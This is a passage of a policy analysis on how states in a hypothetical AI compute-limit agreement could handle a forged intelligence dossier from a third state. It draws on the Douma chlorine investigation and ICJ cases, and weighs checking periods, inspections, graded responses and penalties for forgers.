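Suppose the banks and foreign governments do cooperate, and A's investigators conclude that C forged the dossier. By then A may have imposed sanctions on B or bombed it. If B accepts the conclusion, the two states can repair their agreement and act together against C. If B rejects it, B will go on treating A as the aggressor, and C will keep most of what it gained.

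### Why each side doubts the messenger

B's claim that C made the dossier carries as little weight as its denial of the charge. A also has a motive to blame C, because A's leaders would then be victims of a fraud, rather than people who punished an innocent country through carelessness or on a pretext.

Other states have more reason to believe A when it admits its error than when it blames C. Suppose other governments think the dossier is equally likely to be forged or genuine, and expect A to withdraw the charge 60 per cent of the time if the dossier is forged but only 5 per cent of the time if it is genuine. A withdrawal then raises their estimate of the chance of forgery from 50 to about 92 per cent. B already knows that the charge is false, but not whether C or A invented it. Suppose B thinks the two are equally likely, and expects A to blame C 60 per cent of the time if C did it and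 50 per cent of the time if A did. A's accusation then raises B's suspicion of C only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

Foreign experts help convince other states less than one might expect. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. South Korea investigated with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. In May it announced that a North Korean torpedo was responsible and displayed torpedo parts from the seabed. North Korea called the evidence a fabrication, and China and Russia did not endorse the finding. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker. Sweden was the only foreign participant other than the United States and its allies, which gave doubters an easy objection.

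### How much proof is enough

International law has no single standard of proof. Inquiries into atrocities usually look for "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard has no set percentage and leaves room for some doubt. It suits bodies whose findings start a process, such as a prosecution or a vote.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires stronger proof for very serious charges. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and applied the same standard to whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness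 of the allegation. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but did not find that Serbia itself had committed genocide.

The choice of standard could decide the case against C. In the earlier example, the findings about forgery, authorship and sponsorship together left only a 46 per cent chance that C had ordered the dossier, which would probably not satisfy either standard. If "fully conclusive" meant 95 per cent, investigators would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each of the three findings. Forging a dossier is a much lesser wrong than genocide, but C would argue that a forgery that led to a missile strike is grave enough for the stricter standard.

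A high standard of proof protects innocent states from wrongful blame, but it also lets careful forgers escape. A might have attacked B when it thought there was a 14 per cent chance that B was cheating, yet no court would let A blame C on such a probability.

### Testing a claim of staging: Douma, 2018

The closest precedent for an international finding on a false-flag claim comes from Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, 43 people died in an apartment building there. Western governments accused Syria of dropping chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia said armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support to frame the Syrian army.

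The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria on 14 April 2018. A week later, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, took samples at the scene. In March 2019 they found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. They had no mandate to identify the attacker, a task that fell to a separate Investigation and Identification Team, which worked on the case from January 2021 to December 2022.

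The team considered four scenarios in its final report, OPCW (2023). Somebody might have brought chemical weapons to the buildings and used them there, dropped them from the air, or launched them from the ground. Or there might have been no chemical attack, and somebody spread chemicals afterwards to fake one. For each scenario, the team asked whether commanders had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. It then listed the specific acts that staging would have required and looked for evidence of each.

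| How somebody might have staged the attack | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Spreading household bleach or pesticides | Strongly chlorinated compounds lay near the cylinders and weaker ones in the street, as they would after a gas release |
| Bringing in people killed elsewhere | Verified videos showed no visible wounds, and the stiffness of the bodies indicated death at most about 9 to 16 hours earlier |
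| Placing the gas cylinders by hand or dropping them from nearby buildings | The damage implied falls of at least 175 metres at one building and about 140 metres at the other |
| Launching the cylinders from the ground | They were larger than any improvised rockets documented in Syria and showed no sign of a motor |

The chemical evidence is the hardest to explain as staged. Investigators examined data from 70 samples, and none contradicted a release of gas from the cylinders. Someone staging the scene would have had to guess where inspectors would take samples in two buildings and create the right concentration at each spot. They would also have had to know how chlorine gas changes compounds in conifer wood, which scientists had not yet described in the form the investigators relied on.

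The evidence for an air attack was more circumstantial. Five helicopters of a suitable type left a Syrian air base between 19:00 and 19:40, and observers saw five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace, and the team had no conclusive information that any air force other than Syria's flew those helicopters. It left out evidence that it could not corroborate, including accounts from two sources that Syrian officers had discussed using chlorine that evening, and put little weight on a purported radio transcript whose timing did not fit.

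On 27 January 2023 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It could not establish the specific chain of command. It had no authority to convict anyone or make a finding of noncompliance.

Syria refused to let the team visit the site and announced in 2021 that the cylinders no longer existed, so the team had to rely on the earlier inspectors' samples and on photographs, videos and simulations. This weakens the team's case, but it weakens Syria's more. Syria controlled Douma from soon after the attack and would have had the best chance of finding proof of staging, but neither it nor Russia provided any.

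### Why the finding did not end the dispute

Syria's foreign ministry totally rejected the OPCW's report on the Douma chlorine attack, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. At the Security Council on 7 February 2023, Russia's ambassador called the investigation team illegitimate, said that for Moscow it "does not exist", and accused it of breaking the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample. China objected to the team's methods and Iran called the report flawed. *'Reasonable Grounds to Believe' Syrian Government Used Chlorine Gas on Douma Residents*, the United Nations' summary of the debate, reports the reply of the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, that at least 20 international bodies use the same standard of proof and that the neighbouring buildings were hardly 16 metres taller than the ones the cylinders hit.

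Critics objected that the team should not exist, because the OPCW's members had exceeded their powers when they created it by a majority vote. Chemical evidence could not settle that objection. According to a July 2020 paper in the records of the OPCW (2020), Western countries forced the team on the organisation against the treaty's principle of consensus. Arias replied that the treaty lets the members' conference consider any matter within its scope. Russia's ambassador made the fairer point that the three Western governments had punished Syria before any inspector reached the site, but this does not help to establish who dropped the cylinders.

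Some doubts came from inside the OPCW. An engineer there, Ian Henderson, wrote an unapproved paper arguing that somebody had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. It leaked in 2019. Another former inspector, Brendan Whelan, accused the organisation of suppressing evidence. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), sharply critical of both men, reports that a labour tribunal later awarded Whelan 20,000 euros because the OPCW had disciplined him unfairly. The tribunal did not consider what happened in Douma, but believers in the staging theory treated the award as vindication.

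Al-Bab also argues that secrecy made the OPCW vulnerable. Its confidentiality rules protected witnesses and experts but kept outsiders from following its reasoning, which gave activists room to speculate. Governments could also exploit fragments of secret material. In a separate case, Russia's foreign minister quoted a confidential laboratory report on the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, and presented a second chemical mentioned in it as the real poison. The OPCW explained days later that the chemical came from a control sample used to test the laboratories.

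The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 made witnesses freer to talk. Two doctors and a nurse said that the government had forced them to give international investigators false testimony (Abou Rahal, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024). In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used in a 2013 attack on Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The munitions prove that the old government hid weapons from inspectors, but not what happened in Douma.

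The Douma finding took four years and nine months, long enough for seventeen training runs of a hundred days each. In an AI case, inspectors could probably disprove the alleged training run much faster, because an innocent B would have more reason than Syria to let them into its buildings. But they would find it harder to prove who forged the dossier, because files don't leave physical traces like the gas in the woodwork at Douma.

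### Qatar v. Bahrain: dropping the evidence

States sometimes deal with suspect documents by agreeing to ignore them. In 1991 Qatar asked the ICJ to settle a territorial dispute with Bahrain, including the ownership of the Hawar Islands. It filed its full written case in 1996 with 82 documents that Bahrain challenged as forgeries. Fortier (2001) wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Fortier* that the documents were almost the only basis for Qatar's claim to the islands. Bahrain had appointed Fortier to the case, but he accepted Qatar's disclaimer of the documents and its apologies.

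The International Court of Justice asked Qatar to report on the authenticity of each of 82 documents. Qatar stated in its interim report that it would disregard six of them because nobody had located the originals. It later dropped all 82 "for the purposes of the present case". The Court's summary, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*, records a February 1999 order that the next round of written arguments would not rely on them.

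The Court never said who made the documents. In its 2001 judgment, it only recounted the parties' letters about them, and Fortier thought this was a failure of duty. He argued that the documents had "infected" Qatar's whole case because some resurfaced in its later arguments. The Court awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain and Zubarah, a disputed area on the mainland, to Qatar.

A could do something similar and withdraw the dossier from its dispute with B without naming a forger. This would be quick and would spare both governments an argument about C that they might not be able to settle. But C would escape blame, and suspicion would remain. For example, Courthouse News reports that a lawyer who had represented Bahrain later appeared for the United Arab Emirates against Qatar and told the Court that Qatar had submitted at least 82 forged documents in the earlier case. A would also have to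 search its other assessments for conclusions based on the dossier.

### When a private forger's act counts as a state's

If A and B pursue C, they need to show that the forgery was legally C's act. The main rules are the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat many of them as binding custom, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's act. Under Article 8, a private person's act counts if that person was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

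The ICJ interprets "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it required "effective control" of the particular operation. Even financing, organising and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operation were not enough, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission's commentary follows the stricter test, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), as did the ICJ in the Bosnian case.

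| Who forged the dossier | Does the forgery count as C's act? |
|---|---|
| An officer of C's intelligence service, on orders | Yes |
| The same officer, using official powers but disobeying orders | Yes |
| A contractor whom C told to forge it | Yes |
| A contractor whom C paid to damage the agreement, and who chose forgery | Probably not |
| A private group that C knew about and left alone | No, but C may be responsible for failing to stop it |
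| A private group whose forgery C later adopts as its own | Yes |

C can therefore reduce its legal risk by giving money and a general aim but no instructions. The fifth row draws on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, and would not blame Yugoslavia without more certainty. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Investigators might likewise be able to prove that C knew about the forgery even if they could not prove that C ordered it.

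A and B would also have to show that C broke an obligation it owed them. No general treaty forbids a state from forging evidence against another. A and B could invoke the customary rule against intervention in other states' affairs, but that rule concerns coercion, and C would reply that it had only deceived them. A ban written into the AI agreement would bind C only if C had joined.

If C is responsible, it must stop and repair the harm by restoring what it can, paying compensation or apologising. A and B may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending a trade agreement with C. These must be proportionate and aim to make C comply, not to punish it. They cannot involve force, and A and B should normally ask C to comply and offer to negotiate first. A forgery is not an armed attack, so it would not by itself give them a right to strike C in self-defence.

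The same rules apply to A. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own judgement does so at its own risk. If A suspended a treaty with B because of the dossier, it would owe B reparation even if it had honestly believed the charge. If A merely stopped chip sales that it had never promised, it would probably owe nothing. The prospect of reparation would give A a financial reason to blame C, and B a financial reason to keep the blame on A.

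### Evidence that a government cannot show

The best proof against C might be an intercepted call or a report from an informant in C's intelligence service. Showing it to other states could lead C to change how it communicates, or get the informant killed. Governments have occasionally revealed such intelligence anyway. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States played intercepted recordings of the pilot at the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had been evasive, admitted the shooting that day.

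Twenty years later the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepts to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. The recordings were genuine, but his conclusion was wrong. Listeners in 1983 could hear a pilot report that he had destroyed his target, whereas in 2003 they had to trust an American interpretation of ambiguous remarks. An intercept in which C's officers mention "the package" would also depend on interpretation, so B would have good reason to doubt it.

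The ICJ may ask for a document but cannot force a state to produce it. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian case, the Court declined to call on Serbia to supply uncensored minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, which Bosnia hoped would prove its claim. C could withhold its files in the same way, and A and B would still need fully conclusive evidence.

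One compromise is to let outsiders question the people who analysed the secret, but not see it. Malik and colleagues propose this for parliaments that oversee cyber weapons. They reason that a written summary is easy to invent, but a false account is hard to keep consistent when several people must answer follow-up questions. They know of no direct test of the idea. A might accept questioning by B's experts, or by experts from a country that both trust, though even an analyst's refusal to answer can reveal something about a source.

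### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Some people want to take these judgements away from governments that have a stake in them. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate cyberattacks and share evidence about who was responsible. The same year researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of academics and companies with no government members, so that no state could steer its findings. A standing body could keep laboratories, trained staff and agreed methods ready and, unlike an accusing government, would have no earlier accusation to defend.

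Such bodies have met political objections before. Security Council Report's *Syria (Chemical Weapons)* (2023) explains how three consecutive Russian vetoes in late 2017 ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The later OPCW team survived because no single state could veto it, but Russia could then call it illegitimate. A guilty member can stop a body that needs every member's consent, and if consent isn't required, it can say that it never agreed to the procedure.

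An independent body would also have no informants or intercepts of its own, so it would depend on governments for its best evidence. A forger could supply false material to it as easily as to A. Spies would target it too. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park.

Mistakes by a single official attribution body would carry more authority than anyone else's. After the Olympic Destroyer attack, rival researchers could correct one another in public. A single official body might have trusted the file record that matched North Korean malware, blamed North Korea, and been slow to retract the accusation.

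Russia used its vetoes to protect an ally. In the AI case both leading powers would be victims, so they might prefer a joint investigation, much as they would share decisions in the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Suppose A's and B's investigators would each blame C 80 per cent of the time if C were guilty and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. One team is then four times as likely to blame C if C is guilty as if it is innocent. If the teams work independently, they are sixteen times as likely to both blame C if it is guilty as if it is innocent.

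That gain disappears if A and B both find it convenient to blame C. After a mistaken strike, they might well rather blame a weak outsider than argue about A's recklessness. Other states would still need to see the evidence and hear C's answer to it. If C were an ally of A or B, the joint investigation might break down for the same reason the Syrian one did.

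## Safeguards and what they cost

Even a successful joint investigation of C would come after A had acted on the dossier. A and B could prevent more harm by agreeing in advance how to handle accusations, so that a forgery fails or leads only to steps they can reverse. But every safeguard has drawbacks, and most would also help a state that really was cheating.

### Asking before acting

A direct channel lets A raise the accusation with B before acting. This keeps A's analysts from settling on an explanation that nobody outside A has had a chance to contradict. B can do more than deny the accusation. For example, it can point out that the address belongs to a warehouse, or invite A to inspect it. B may also reveal that it has received a similar dossier about A, which would be a strong sign that a third party is involved.

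The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could serve as a safeguard. Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September, and the proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) described a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

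Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The two governments would have to agree that the channel could also carry questions about the other side's suspected training. If they exclude export controls from the arrangement, it will not cover the sanction that A would be most likely to use.

Asking B reveals what A suspects. If B is guilty, it would gain a few days to move chips and might work out who had informed on it. A could reduce this risk by asking about ten sites at once, including nine it does not suspect, but B would then have to account for all ten. Impostors could also try to use the channel, just as one telephoned Pakistan's president on an ordinary line in 2008. Staff should therefore confirm every message by calling back on a number they already have.

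### A fixed time for checking

A and B could each promise to wait a set number of days after accusing the other before doing anything irreversible, including launching a strike, withdrawing from the agreement or starting a new training run of its own. The delay would weaken the claim that helps a forger most, which is that there is no time to check.

The main objection is that a real cheater would get the same number of days. How much that matters depends on how many chips it has hidden. Sixteen H100s, by Scher and colleagues' calculation, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. Each chip therefore performs

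10^22 / (16 × 7.3) ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day

This is twice the rate behind the earlier figure of 23,000 chips, because it assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast. A cheater in a hurry would probably use the faster method. At 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, a thousand hidden chips would perform 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in five days, which is 43 per cent of the 10^24 limit. The table gives other cases as multiples of the limit, and its last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard such a cluster would be to find.

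| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit | After 5 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.77 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.43 | 2.6 | 7.7 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4.3 | 26 | 77 | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 43 | 260 | 770 | Easy |

A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the limit in little more than a day, so no useful checking period could prevent that breach. Waiting only affects how far past the limit the cheater gets. In the running example, B would supposedly perform 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, so if B is guilty, each day of waiting would let it add another 10^24 FLOP, which is equal to the entire legal limit.

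A cheater with a small cluster would gain much less. A thousand chips would reach about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days, slightly below the figure of about 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a model that anybody can download. Better algorithms would make the cheater's model more capable than DeepSeek-V3, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cheater could train as capable a model in thirty days next year as in ninety days now. Their draft bans the research behind this trend, but if some of that research continued despite the ban, the checking period would have to shrink.

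A and B could therefore set the waiting period by the size of the alleged cluster: five days for 10,000 chips or more, thirty days for about 1,000, and ninety days for about 100. During the wait, a cheater would gain no more than 2.6 times the limit at the first two sizes in the table, and 4.3 times the limit with a cluster of exactly 10,000 chips. Nothing else in the dossier should change the period, because C would then allege whatever shortened it. C could still shorten it by alleging a bigger cluster, but bigger clusters are easier to look for.

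We can estimate how long a check is worth waiting for from the earlier harms of 1 for a wrongful strike and 20 for a completed secret run. If the 20 builds up evenly over a hundred days, each day of delay adds 0.2 when B is guilty. If A thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that B is guilty, each day of waiting adds an expected harm of 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028, and striking at once has an expected harm of 0.86 × 1 = 0.86. If the check reveals the truth, A should prefer it as long as it takes less than about 31 days. A ninety-day check would have an expected harm of about 2.5, which is much worse than striking.

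At a 64 per cent chance of guilt, the break-even point falls to about three days. These figures are based on the assumptions that a strike always works, that no check fails and that the harm is spread evenly over the run, though it may come mostly at the end. Even so, the objection seems strong against a wait of months and fairly weak against a wait of days, unless A was already convinced.

### Opening the building

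B could make a standing offer to open any building within a day of A naming it, without waiting for a vote in the Executive Council. This would prevent A from reading silence or delay as guilt. If B announces the offer before anyone accuses it, agreeing to a visit would look like following its own policy rather than giving in to a false charge.

Inspections would require B to reveal secrets, and C could exploit this by naming B's most sensitive military computing centre. B would then have to either expose the site or look guilty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could presume that a state refusing to cooperate has committed a real violation, as they sometimes do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption works well against a cheater, but it could wrongly implicate an innocent state that refuses in order to protect unrelated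 secrets.

Limited access would help, because B needs to prove only that the building does not hold thousands of chips being used for a training run. B can cover unrelated equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention permits during challenge inspections. The MIRI draft already allows for more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. However, covering more equipment makes a clean result weaker evidence that no training run is taking place.

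C could also send one false address after another. Inspections that B volunteers should not count towards the annual cap on challenge inspections, because otherwise a few forged leads could use up the visits A might need to check a real one. Each visit would still disrupt B.

### Reports that share a source

A's analysts could treat all reports of the secret run as one report until someone shows they have separate origins. This would keep circular reporting from lending weight to the accusation, as it did to the Niger papers.

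The rule is also useful inside an elaborate monitoring system. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Six layers give six chances to catch a cheater, but one planted informant could appear in three of them by contacting the whistleblower programme, giving an interview and talking to A's spies.

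This rule would require intelligence services to tell each other more about their sources. Many follow the "third party rule", which forbids them to pass on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. As a compromise, each service could let a single trusted officer compare the origins of two reports and answer only "same", "separate" or "cannot tell". An answer of "cannot tell" would count as "same".

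Some real violations would then look less certain than they are, because there may be no safe way to compare the origins of two good informants. A could fail to act on many real violations if it also refused to go beyond investigation without a second, independent source. In the earlier example of 100,000 situations, A received 300 genuine dossiers and 1,881 false ones. Suppose that a second source turns up half the time when B is guilty and 5 per cent of the time when it is innocent. A would then act on 150 real cases and about 94 false ones. It would be right about 61 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent, but it would let half of the reported cheats carry on. Requiring a second source is probably justified before a missile strike, but not before an inspection.

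### Findings based on measurements

*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles at an altitude of around 20 kilometres. In its scenario, states agree on how much cooling to allow. One member then accuses another of injecting too much and causing a severe drought, and demands concessions.

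Under their proposal, the first question is whether the measured effect of the particle layer exceeded the agreed amount. If it did not, the complaint has no basis under the agreement, even if the drought was real. If it did, markers in the particles identify whose they were. Three of the four authors work for Stardust, a company researching the technology, and the fourth advises the company, so they have an interest in showing that states could govern the technology. But their rule does not depend on that interest, and it suits AI limits quite well.

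In an AI agreement, a finding of noncompliance would require measurements showing more than 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors could calculate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they had run. Letters about B's ambitions or its fear of discovery could only tell inspectors where to look, so a persuasive document could not lead to a finding by itself. In the example, inspectors would be looking for a large power draw, because 23,000 H100s at up to 700 watts each would use up to about 16 megawatts before cooling.

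The comparison fails in one important respect. Particles in the stratosphere spread around the world, and any state with the right equipment can sample them, whereas a data centre's owner can refuse access. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear inspections have worked less well at undeclared sites because governments could keep inspectors out. Their own scheme avoids that weakness only because no government can block access to the stratosphere.

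The rule therefore works best when the accusation concerns a declared site where meters already run. When the accusation concerns a hidden site, the rule protects an innocent B from being convicted on documents alone, but it also protects a guilty B whose machines nobody has found. A could still act on its own intelligence, but without the authority of a finding.

Readings from monitoring instruments can also be wrong, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around monitoring on and beside chips until researchers make substantial progress. Sharing the raw readings would help, because B and independent experts could then challenge them. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already sends its data to every signatory. It has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty has never entered into force, which suggests that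 states can build a shared measuring system before they agree to a binding limit.

### Responses that A can undo

If A starts with small steps, a forgery does less damage before somebody exposes it. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to acting on ambiguous findings. A scheme for such cases could have five steps.

| Step | In the example | Cost to an innocent B | How A reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
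| Clarification | A asks about ten sites, including the named one | Staff time and some disclosure | Closes the inquiry |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors visit the named building | Disruption and perhaps lost secrets | Withdraws the inspectors, but cannot forget what they saw |
| Tighter checks | Inspectors visit B's largest declared sites more often | Higher running costs | Returns to the old schedule |
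| Temporary pause | B cuts the power to the named building | Idle machines and unhappy customers | Lets B switch the power on |
| Partial penalties | A holds back some new chip deliveries | Delayed projects | Delivers the chips and pays for the delay |

At a 14 per cent chance of guilt, A would ask for clarification and an inspection. If B refused the inspection, A could ask for tighter checks and a pause. A clean inspection would end the matter. Partial penalties should wait until inspectors have measured something. Each step should expire on a set date unless A produces new evidence. Otherwise it could continue after the forgery is exposed, as the blockade of Qatar did.

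A pause best answers the objection about delay, since machines without power cannot train anything while inspectors travel. A could check from thermal images that the building had gone cold, but a pause covers only machines that A can locate. If the building held 23,000 H100s that served customers and would last four years, a month's pause would waste about $15 million of their $700 million cost, plus whatever B's companies lost in business. That loss is small compared with the harm of a wrongful strike, but large enough that C might consider the pause a success in itself.

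Scher and colleagues mention enforcing a pause with chips that would stop unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. A government could restore a lapsed licence, but not a cluster that a mutual kill switch had shut down. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any monitoring tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest that several parties approve each use. If one government's refusal is enough to stop the chips, C has to deceive only that government, but if several must agree, a single ally among them could protect a real cheater.

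A cheating state could also accept the mild steps and keep training in the meantime. If A took five days over clarification, a week over inspection and two weeks over tighter checks before it asked for a pause, the alleged run would grow by 26 times the legal limit. A should therefore ask for clarification, request an inspection and propose a pause on the same day, and keep the slower steps for cases where B refuses.

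### Penalties for forgers, whoever they are

The MIRI draft sets no penalty for forging a report, but A and B could agree on one in advance. They might promise to cut a guilty state's access to chips, to prosecute private forgers, and to extradite or try suspects found on their own territory. Such penalties could deter a forger before a dossier exists. With the earlier numbers and a 20 per cent chance of identification, forging is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds (10 − 1) / 0.2 = 45, compared with the 30 assumed before. At a 10 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed 90.

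The penalties have to cover officials in A and B, as well as the allies of both. Otherwise the people with the best access to A's intelligence system would have the least to fear. Governments will find this hard to accept because a prosecution would reveal that their own service had deceived them. A desperate state or an apocalyptic group would ignore any penalty.

Penalties for forgery might also lead an engineer with a real but incomplete document to keep quiet, for fear that someone would call it a forgery. If penalties halve the number of forged dossiers in the earlier example, from 891 to about 446, and deter no honest sources, the share of dossiers that are true rises from 14 to 17 per cent. If they also silence a third of the honest sources, the share falls to 12 per cent, and A misses a hundred real violations it would otherwise have heard about. Penalties that frighten honest people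 could therefore leave A worse informed than no penalties. Penalties should apply only to deliberate fabrication, proved to a high standard.

### How forgers would adapt

Forgers would look for the moments when these rules are weakest. A crisis is the obvious one, as the hoax call of 2008 and the false report on the Chinese ship showed. A crisis may also make A more suspicious of B, and if A's suspicion rises from 14 to 64 per cent, the wait A finds worthwhile shrinks from a month to three days.

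The checking period should therefore still apply during a crisis, but only to the AI accusation, so that it never stops a state from defending itself against an actual attack. A separate line for military communication would keep an AI dispute from competing for attention with news of ships and aircraft. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

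C has another opportunity when a quarrel suspends inspections, or when a state has given notice that it will leave the agreement. A real cheater would choose the same moment, so A can infer very little from the timing about whether it faces cheating or a false flag. A also loses the inspections that could tell them apart. Cameras, seals and meters that keep working after inspectors leave would preserve some of the evidence. A stricter rule would automatically shut down large clusters whenever inspections stopped, but either side could then shut down the other's AI industry by starting a quarrel, and C would have a new reason to provoke one.

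C might also make many small accusations. A can take its time with these, because a hundred hidden chips would not reach the limit within ninety days. The burden would fall mostly on B, which would have to answer each one. As documents lost influence, forgers would have more reason to interfere with measurements, which is a good reason for A and B to keep separate instruments and compare their readings.

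### What could start now

The two governments cannot use the incident channel to formally accuse each other of a breach, because no limit on training exists. They could still use it to agree on how each would handle an alarming report about the other's AI work. Scher and colleagues' own plan for reaching a full agreement starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

| Safeguard | Possible now | Needs a treaty |
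|---|---|---|
| Direct channel | Agree that it may carry questions about suspected secret projects, and name the staff | A duty to answer by a deadline |
| Checking period | Each side promises to ask and wait before acting | A binding period set by cluster size |
| Inspection | Visits by invitation | A right to inspect |
| Counting reports once | Each intelligence service adopts the rule by itself | A common rule for a joint body |
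| Measured findings | Joint tests of instruments at a volunteer's data centre | A legal limit to measure against |
| Graded responses | Each side explains its own steps to the other | Joint decisions and licensed chips |
| Penalties for forgers | Prosecution under existing national law, and a joint statement | Common penalties against states |

The count-once rule is the easiest to adopt, because a government can check where its own reports come from without anyone's permission. The two sides could set up the channel next and test it. Yahav and colleagues suggest exercises in which one member departs from its commitments by an announced amount, to see whether the others detect it and respond properly. American and Chinese officials could rehearse with a dossier that both know to be false, and time how long each side takes to reach the right person and get an answer. Each would learn something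 about the other's procedures, a small drawback but one that intelligence services will notice.

A promise to wait would not bind either government, but it would be easier to check than a promise to ignore provocation, because B could see whether A had acted before the waiting period ended. Leaders under pressure at home could also cite the promise as a reason not to act yet.
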